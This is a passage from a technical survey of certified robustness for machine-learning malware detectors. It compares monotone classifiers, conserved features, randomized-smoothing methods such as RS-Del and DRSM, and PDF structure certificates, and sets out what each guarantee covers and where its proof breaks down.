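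*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to execution logs. Each new line can only raise the malware score, so a program can't lower its score by adding harmless activity, and a detector can raise the alarm before the program finishes.

### Features the malware cannot do without

Attackers who can both add and remove features defeat a purely monotone guarantee, and Herzog and colleagues leave removals out of scope. Tong and colleagues look for features that limit these attackers too. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. In a malicious PDF, the path to a script that runs when the document opens is likely to be conserved.

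Statistical feature selection can't find conserved features because it looks for differences between malicious and benign files. A missing author name, for example, may be a strong sign of malware because attackers don't bother to add one, but they easily could. Tong and colleagues instead identify conserved features by examining which changes stop a file from working maliciously.

For a linear classifier, conserved features can give a certificate that holds for changes of any size. The developer assumes the attacker keeps the conserved features and sets every other feature to the value that lowers the score most. Suppose the SEND_SMS permission and the device-ID call are conserved in sample A. The worst score is then 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the original detector has no certificate. Without negative weights, the worst score is 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9, and the verdict withstands any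 change to the other features, including removals.

However, the definition only considers changing one feature at a time. Removing a call can break a program that would still work if the attacker replaced the call with an equivalent one. A certificate therefore requires the stronger condition that no permitted combination of edits removes the feature.

Tong and colleagues did not calculate certificates. They used conserved features to improve adversarial training, which they tested against EvadeML's attacks on real PDFs.

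| PDF classifier | No defence | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on EvadeML's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, 6,087 features | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, 961 features | 2% | 70% | 98% |

Each figure is the percentage of the 100 malicious files on which EvadeML failed. The middle column excludes the improvement from holding the conserved features fixed.

### Properties that hold for every input

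A certified radius applies to only one file, and high certified accuracy on a test set may not hold for next year's malware. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) therefore train classifiers to satisfy conditions on every possible input. Monotonicity is one of these global properties, and two others have simple equivalents for linear classifiers with yes/no features.

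- Stability means that changing one chosen feature never moves the score by more than a constant c. For a linear classifier, the smallest possible c is the absolute weight of that feature, so Sec-SVM's limits guarantee stability for every feature.
- High confidence means that if the classifier is, say, at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, no change to a set of cheaply altered features can reverse the verdict. A linear classifier has this property if the absolute weights of those features add up to no more than the score that corresponds to 98%, which is about 3.9 under the usual logistic formula.

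The high-confidence property allows a classifier to use features that Incer and colleagues had to discard because they are easy to change both ways. These features can help decide borderline cases, while clear cases don't depend on them. In the six-feature detector, the interface-library call and the sharing intent filter have absolute weights of 0.8 and 0.5, so any app that scores at least 1.3 is still classified as malicious however the attacker changes those two features.

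A developer can check these conditions for a linear classifier by inspecting its weights. Chen, Liao and colleagues use a more flexible classifier that adds up the outputs of many logical rules, so they need a separate verifier. The verifier searches all inputs for a counterexample, such as two websites that differ only in their number of background processes, where the one with more processes gets a lower score. Training then continues under a constraint that rules out this counterexample, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none.

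The evaluation covered websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency and Twitter spam, but not malware files. A classifier for Twitter spam accounts satisfied five properties at once, but its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of ordinary boosted trees. None of these properties guarantees that the classifier will detect new malware, since even a classifier that never flags anything is monotone.

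### Ordering programs by possible edits

Gimenez and colleagues start from the edits rather than the features. For a set M of permitted edits, they write P ≤_M P′ if some series of those edits turns program P into program P′. Every program is related to itself, and if P ≤_M P′ and P′ ≤_M P″, then P ≤_M P″. Many pairs of programs aren't related. If the edits are reversible, two different programs can each be reachable from the other.

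A detector is robust if no path in this ordering leads from a program it labels malicious to one it labels benign. Their first proposition generalizes the earlier proof by showing that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotone and P ≤_M P′ always implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). Reversible edits make this condition restrictive, because two programs that attackers can turn into each other must have identical feature vectors.

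Many common features can decrease even when the attacker only adds content to a file. The EMBER feature set, for example, records how often each byte value occurs as a proportion of the total, so adding other bytes lowers the proportion for a given byte.

Their second proposition is the converse. Any robust detector's features can be transformed so that a monotone classifier on the transformed features gives the same results. The transformation can produce a single feature that is 1 if the robust detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Permitted edits can't lower this feature, because they can't change a robust detector's verdict from malicious to benign. The rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is monotone and reproduces every verdict.

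Gimenez and colleagues use the detector's score as the new feature instead of its verdict. They assume in their proof that permitted edits never lower the score, although their definition of robustness covers only the verdict. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and −0.1 and a bias of −0.5 can meet the definition without meeting the assumption. Attackers who can only add features can lower its score from 0.5 to 0.4, but they can never change a malicious verdict. Using the verdict as the new feature avoids the problem.

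The converse means that a developer who considers only monotone classifiers doesn't, in principle, exclude any robust detector. But it proves only that suitable features exist, and the proof constructs them from a robust detector the developer must already have. It also doesn't show that an accurate robust detector exists, since a detector that flags everything is robust too.

### Learning the transformation from attacks

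Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT detector is designed to learn this transformation. Its first layer forms weighted sums of the original features, and a monotone network classifies the results. If attackers can replace the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx and back again, either function's count can fall. A new feature equal to a times the first count plus c times the second changes by c − a under one replacement and by a − c under the reverse. To ensure that neither replacement lowers the feature, a must equal c, so the layer has to give the two counts equal weight. Incer and colleagues did this by hand when they merged the two ways of loading a library.

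In general, let Δ be the set of all feature changes that single edits can cause, and let L be the first layer. If L(δ) has no negative entries for any δ in Δ, then a series of edits with changes δ₁, …, δ_m gives

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δ_m) ≥ 0

The transformed features can only rise, so the monotone network's score can't fall. This is the paper's third proposition, and it requires Δ to be finite and known during training. For a purely linear detector, the guarantee reduces to the condition that w·δ ≥ 0 for every possible edit δ. Banning negative weights is the special case in which each edit adds a single feature.

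Gimenez and colleagues tested these detectors as in their comparison of feature sets, with eight attacks on 200 samples. The last column shows the share of samples that the detector caught under all eight attacks.

| Detector | Features | ROC AUC | Samples resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Learned layer with an ordinary network | EMBER | 94.3% | 91.0% |
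| ERDALT (learned layer with a monotone network) | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that no example attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |

On the standard features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. The attacks could lower some of those features, and lowering a feature never raises a monotone classifier's score. The learned layer corrected much of this weakness.

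The monotone network on the 40 hand-picked features is provably robust, provided that attackers can't lower any of those features. However, its ROC AUC was much lower than that of the ordinary network on the same features, which also resisted every attack. Testing 200 samples can't establish that the two detectors are equally safe, because even with no successful evasions, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

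The random forest in the table did better than ERDALT on both measures, with only a simple filter that discarded every feature an example attack had lowered. The forest isn't monotone, so the first proposition doesn't apply to it. Monotone boosted trees trained on the same filtered features also resisted every attack, with a ROC AUC of 86.7%.

Neither the filter nor ERDALT provides a certificate, because the example attacks may not include every possible edit. An attacker who can repeat an edit missing from the examples may be able to lower a feature far enough to evade detection. The 4% of samples that evaded ERDALT show that the conditions of the third proposition did not hold in practice. Either the examples missed some feature changes, or training left some negative entries in L(δ), since it only penalises them.

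The PDF experiments by Tong and colleagues show that success against a known attack can be misleading. Classifiers retrained on EvadeML's files resisted EvadeML almost completely but were fragile against other attacks on real files. Classifiers trained on altered feature vectors, with the conserved features held fixed, remained robust against all the attacks tested, including some that defeated the conserved features.

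## Certificates stated for files or built by random sampling

Flip counts and monotone guarantees apply to files only if the developer knows in detail how edits affect feature extraction. A developer can avoid this requirement by measuring the attacker's changes to the file itself, for instance in bytes, and certifying the whole detector from file to verdict. The exact linear formula then no longer applies, because the path from bytes to verdict isn't linear. Many of these certificates instead use randomized smoothing, in which the detector classifies many randomly altered copies of its input and returns the majority verdict.

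### Gaussian noise and the linear classifier

A vote over random copies of an input can support a proof of robustness because a small change to the input barely changes the probability distribution of the copies. The share of copies classified as malicious therefore can't change much either, whichever classifier is used.

The best-known version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. Let p be the probability that the classifier flags a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority verdict stays malicious for every change with an ℓ2 size below

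R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function.

With a linear classifier, noise ε changes the score by w·ε, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The probability of a malicious vote is therefore

p = Φ( f(x) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

The probability p is at least one half exactly when f(x) is at least 0, so the smoothed classifier has the same decision boundary as the original for any σ. Putting p into the formula for R gives f(x)/‖w‖₂, which also doesn't depend on σ and is the exact ℓ2 radius that the developer could already calculate without noise.

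In practice, smoothing a linear classifier reduces the certified radius, because the developer must estimate p from a limited number of copies. Sample A has an exact ℓ2 radius of 1.10. With σ = 1, its true p is 86.4%. If 864 of 1,000 copies come out malicious, a standard method gives a lower limit for p of 82.7% at 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of only 0.94. Smoothing is useful for neural networks whose exact radius nobody can calculate, and for measures of change that no norm captures, such as the number of inserted bytes.

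### Deleting bytes at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, measure changes to a program by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Under this measure, inserting one byte at the start of a file counts as one edit even though it moves every later byte. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the file, deleting each byte independently with probability q, for example 99.5%.
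2. Classify each copy with a MalConv network trained on files thinned in this way, and take the majority verdict.
3. Classify 4,000 new copies to find a lower limit for the vote share p that holds with 95% confidence.
4. Convert that limit into a certified number of edits.

The proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who substitutes r bytes. With probability q^r, random deletion removes all r of the bytes that differ. What remains comes only from bytes that the two files share, so these copies of the original and edited files have the same distribution. The other copies make up a share of 1 − q^r, and in the worst case all of them change from malicious to benign. The malicious share therefore stays at or above

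p − (1 − q^r)

and the verdict holds as long as this is at least one half. For other edits, the proof compares both files with the longest sequence of bytes they have in common. It shows that r edits of any kind reduce this lower limit by no more than r substitutions do.

An attacker who can only insert bytes does less damage. Deletion removes all the inserted bytes with probability q^r, and the copies where this happens are distributed like copies of the original, so the malicious share is at least q^r × p. The following table applies the two limits with q = 99.5%.

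| Malicious share of votes, p | Certified edits of any kind | Certified insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 138 | 138 |
| 90% | 101 | 117 |
| 70% | 44 | 67 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 edits at this deletion rate. To certify more, the developer has to delete more of each copy, which eventually leaves too little to classify. Huang and colleagues measured this on about 13,900 Windows programs, half of them malicious, with the false positive rate set to 0.5%.

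| Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the certified accuracy for 128 edits was 91%. Surprisingly, the network could still recognise malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signs of malware may be redundant, or may survive deletion as byte frequencies do. Deletion reduced accuracy more on their second collection, taken from VirusTotal in 2020, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

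A developer can increase the radius for malware by giving up robustness for benign verdicts. When 5% of the votes were enough to flag a file, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for benign ones. The detector still missed about 7% of malware. Huang and colleagues kept the false positive rate at 0.5% by making the network stricter about each vote.

Certifying the 13,900 files at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file, though Huang and colleagues had not optimised the software. Classifying all the files once without smoothing took five minutes. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of copies. The exact certificate for a linear classifier has no sampling error.

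This guarantee covers feature extraction, since MalConv reads the bytes directly. But the network reads at most 2 MB. If the software truncates a longer file before deleting bytes, an insertion also pushes another byte past the cut-off and so counts as two edits.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version that deletes whole machine instructions. At a 99.5% deletion rate, its accuracy was 96.8% and its median radius was 137 units, where a unit can contain several bytes. A disassembler, a program that translates bytes into instructions, first has to divide the file into these units. One edit by an attacker can change many units if it causes the disassembler to divide the rest of the file differently. The disassembler then plays the same role as feature extraction in Drebin, and the developer again needs a limit on how much one edit can change its output.

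A fixed deletion rate that leaves enough of a large file may leave almost nothing of a small one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the input and extends the proof to cover this. On natural-language tasks, the median number of texts that a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This represents a modest number of extra edits, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of edits. For byte files, each further edit multiplies the number of possible files by at least about 255, so 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to at most about twelve extra edits.

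### Voting over windows of a file

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) certifies a version of MalConv without random sampling. It divides the network's 2 MB input into equal windows, classifies each window separately, and takes a majority vote in which a tie counts as malicious. DRSM-8, for example, has eight windows of about 256 KB each.

Suppose an attacker overwrites a block of s consecutive bytes, and each window is w bytes long. The block can overlap at most

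Δ = ⌈s/w⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. If a window changes its vote, the malicious side loses one vote and the benign side gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. A malicious verdict is therefore certain to hold if

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ

For a block of 255 KB and DRSM-8, Δ is 2 and the required margin is 4.

| Malicious and benign votes before | Worst case after two windows change | Certified? |
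|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 6 and 2 | Yes |
| 6 and 2 | 4 and 4, a tie | Yes |
| 5 and 3 | 3 and 5 | No |

The vote is a linear classifier with equal weights, and its yes/no features are the verdicts on the windows. Δ is the largest number of these features that one edit can flip. Unlike with Drebin's extractor, this limit is simple to prove, because each window's verdict depends only on the bytes in that window.

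More windows make the vote harder to overturn, but each window then contains less evidence. Saha and colleagues tested the detectors on Windows programs collected in 2022. The table's figures cover benign files as well as malware, so they aren't certified detection rates.

| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified for a smaller block | Certified for a larger block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 98.61% | None | None |
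| DRSM-4 | 98.18% | 12.20% (200 KB) | None |
| DRSM-8 | 97.79% | 40.85% (250 KB) | 18.85% (500 KB) |
| DRSM-16 | 93.30% | 49.17% (120 KB) | 17.01% (480 KB) |
| DRSM-24 | 90.24% | 53.97% (80 KB) | 21.26% (480 KB) |

File size probably explains part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. DRSM doesn't count windows that contain only padding, so a 300 KB program has two votes in DRSM-8 and can never reach a margin of 4. However, the method takes little compute, at most 24 evaluations per file, and gives the same answer every time.

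Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who may overwrite, append or insert a block of bytes, but the formula for Δ doesn't cover insertion. Inserting one byte at the start of a file moves the last byte of each window into the next one, so every window changes, but the formula counts only two. The proof is valid for overwriting, and for appending at the end, where nothing shifts. In an appendix, Saha and colleagues suggest that this shift explains why an attack that enlarges a program's header did unusually well. It evaded DRSM-4 for 72% of the malware and DRSM-8 for 78%, compared with 98% for plain MalConv. With 16 or more windows, it succeeded in at most 2% of cases. These tests don't show whether any of the evading files had a certificate.

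Scattered changes are also outside the threat model. Each single-byte substitution in a different window can change a vote, so even a unanimous vote in DRSM-24 is certified against only twelve such substitutions. Saha and colleagues consider it difficult but feasible for an attacker to deliberately change every window, but they didn't test this attack.

### How the certified amounts compare with real attacks

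Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files from their first collection, with no limit on the size of the changes. They used a deletion rate of 97%, at which the median certified radius is only 22 bytes. The last two columns show the share of malware that evaded each detector.

| Attack | Median edit distance | Unprotected MalConv | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
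| Changes an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Moves pieces of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Fills unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Appends parts of benign programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The 137-byte radius at a deletion rate of 99.5% is larger than the median size of both header attacks, but these attacks hardly worked on the unprotected network either. The attacks that worked change more than a hundred times as many bytes. Protecting the header may matter more for other networks. In tests by Saha and colleagues, attacking the same obsolete part of the header let 49.5% of the malware evade their MalConv when the attacker knew the network.

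Outside the certified radius, smoothing helped in some cases and hurt in others. It made the attack on unused space more successful on the first collection but cut its success rate on the second from 96.0% to 43.9%. It made appending benign content less successful on the first collection but more successful on the second, where the attack evaded RS-Del every time. Huang and colleagues suspect that such large additions drown out the signs of malware, as good words added to spam can do in a spam filter.

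They defend the small radius by comparison with YARA, a widely used system of hand-written detection rules. In 83% of the rule matches they examined, fewer than 128 bytes caused the match, so an attacker could have avoided it by editing those bytes. This shows that small edits matter for that kind of detector, but not that attackers who face a neural network will limit themselves to small edits.

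DRSM's certificates cover enough bytes for the attacks that move code or fill unused space, but they don't apply to these attacks, which spread their changes over several places. Even without a certificate, DRSM reduced the success rate of the attack that moves code from 89.5% against MalConv to 42% with four windows and 1% with 24.

### Bounding changes to a PDF's structure

Counting changed bytes is a poor way to measure some edits, since inserting a hundred pages into a PDF changes many bytes but is a single action for the attacker. Chen and colleagues instead count the main branches changed in the document tree, so the insertion counts as one edit.

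They use interval analysis to certify a neural network under this measure. For insertions into one branch, every feature of that branch that the file lacks can be 0 or 1, and all other features stay fixed. Suppose a unit in the first layer has weights of 0.6 and −0.8 for two such features and receives 0.5 from the rest of the file. Its input can then lie anywhere from −0.3 to 1.1. Because the unit turns negative inputs into 0, its output lies between 0 and 1.1. The analysis carries these ranges through the remaining layers. If the lowest possible malicious score is above the highest possible benign score, no insertion into that branch can change the verdict.

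Simple ranges can be too wide because they let the same feature be 0 for one unit and 1 for another. Chen and colleagues use a version that tracks how units depend on the same features. This problem doesn't arise with a linear classifier.

During training, they add the worst-case loss from this analysis to the ordinary loss. Training the network that resists changes to one branch took 84 minutes, compared with less than a minute for ordinary training.

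A simpler detector in the same paper needs only two minutes of training. It removes each main branch of the PDF in turn and flags the file if an ordinary network flags any of the reduced versions. An attacker who changes one branch can't affect the version without that branch, so the malicious verdict holds if the network flags that version. For insertions into one branch, this detector had certificates for 99.97% of the malicious test files and a false positive rate of 0.26%. Both figures are better than those of the network trained with interval analysis. But the certified share was only 7.43% for deletions in two branches and zero for unlimited insertions.

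Chen and colleagues also tested monotone boosted trees, which were certified against unlimited insertions for 99.04% of the malicious files but against deletions in one branch for 7.67%. An attacker who knew about the monotone constraint and could move the harmful script within the document evaded the trees with every test file by changing at most ten features. Another attacker, who knew how the network with one-branch protection worked, had to change at least 263 features to evade it. Robustness against a small number of both insertions and deletions was more useful here than complete robustness against insertions alone.

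These certificates take the document tree as given, so they may not hold if the PDF reader interprets a file differently from the parser. The parser couldn't process 32 of the 3,448 malicious test files, so those files have no tree and no certificate.

### Does noise on extracted features certify anything?

*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, published in April 2026, describes a framework that adds noise to features rather than bytes and reports a certified radius for each file. The framework divides the 2,381 EMBER features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. It makes each altered copy by keeping 80% of the groups, setting the others to zero, and adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. Boosted trees trained on such copies classify 50 copies of the file and vote. The radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), with a lower confidence limit used for p.

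The data consisted of 26,452 malicious programs and benign ones from several sources. The researchers tested random noise and PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing its behaviour.

| Test | Ordinary trees | Smoothed trees |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files, accuracy | 99.75% | 99.81% |
| Noise in 40% of feature groups, malware detected | 86.97% | 99.62% |
| Malware rewritten by PyMetaEngine, detected | 99.80% | 99.86% |
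| Rewritten malware with noise in 40% of groups, detected | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The ordinary trees detected 99.77% of malware before rewriting and 99.80% afterwards, although the paper concludes that rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors. The smoothed trees did better only when the researchers added random noise, which those trees had been trained to handle. In a second experiment, with MalConv, corrupting 40% of the bytes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 65.54%, while the smoothed network kept 94.76%. The ordinary network still flagged all the malware and its errors were false alarms, so the corruption didn't help malware evade detection.

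None of these tests involves an attacker who looks for the most damaging change. The radius is supposed to cover such an attacker, but the formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature, and here each feature receives noise in only 8% of the copies. For example, suppose a classifier flags a file whenever one particular feature is below 1.01, and the attacker raises that feature from 1.00 to 1.02.

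| What happens to the feature | Share of copies | Votes at 1.00 | Votes at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 20% | Malicious | Malicious |
| Left unchanged | 72% | Malicious | Benign |
| Noise added | 8% | About half malicious | About half malicious |
| Total malicious votes | | 96% | 24% |

If 48 of 50 copies vote malicious at 1.00, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But a change of 0.02 can reverse the majority. Classifying more copies doesn't help, since a more precise estimate of the 96% malicious share would raise the claimed radius to about 0.5.

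Setting groups to zero could support a different kind of proof, similar to the one for random deletion, but not with these settings. Changing one group can affect every copy that keeps it. If 80% of the copies keep the group, even a unanimous malicious vote could fall to 20%. To certify changes to a single group, the detector would have to keep each group in at most half of the copies.

The framework also searches for the largest σ at which the lower limit for p is still above one half, and treats that σ as the maximum guarantee. At that σ, Φ⁻¹(p) is close to zero, so the formula gives a radius close to zero. The σ found by the search measures only how much random noise usually leaves the verdict unchanged. For Sample A, with Gaussian noise on all six features and σ = 10, about 54% of the copies still score as malicious. With enough copies the search could reach any σ, while the true ℓ2 radius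 stays at 1.10.

Choosing σ separately for each file is also a problem because the proof compares an original and an edited file under the same noise, and the search could give the edited file a different σ. *AdaptDel* needed an extended proof to allow variable deletion rates, but the 2026 framework has no equivalent proof.

Even if the radius were valid, it would be too small to cover flipping one yes/no feature, which is a change of size 1. With 50 copies and σ = 0.3, a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 0.3. EMBER also contains counts and sizes, and the paper does not describe rescaling them. In their original units, adding one byte to a file changes its size by 1, which is also outside the radius. Using a fixed σ and adding noise to every feature would make the formula valid, but the certificate would still apply to vectors rather than files.

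### What each certificate bounds

The table includes the exact linear certificate and the monotone guarantee for comparison. A certificate counts as covering feature extraction if its proof starts from the file's bytes.

| Certificate | What it bounds | Is extraction inside? | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear certificate | Number of feature flips | No | Make edits that flip more features than it covers |
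| Monotone classifier | Direction of feature changes, not their number | No | Remove or hide features that count as malicious |
| RS-Del, bytes | Inserted, deleted and substituted bytes, typically up to 137 at a 99.5% deletion rate | Yes | Change thousands of bytes, as successful attacks do |
| RS-Del, instructions | Number of changed instructions or other units | No, it relies on a disassembler | Cause the disassembler to divide the file differently |
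| DRSM | Length of one overwritten or appended block | Yes, for these two kinds of edit | Insert bytes that shift later windows, or change many windows |
| Chen and colleagues, PDF | Number of changed main branches | No, it relies on a parser | Change more branches, or exploit parsing errors |
| *Towards Certified Malware Detection* | ℓ2 change in features, but without a valid proof | No | Make a small change to a feature that rarely receives noise |
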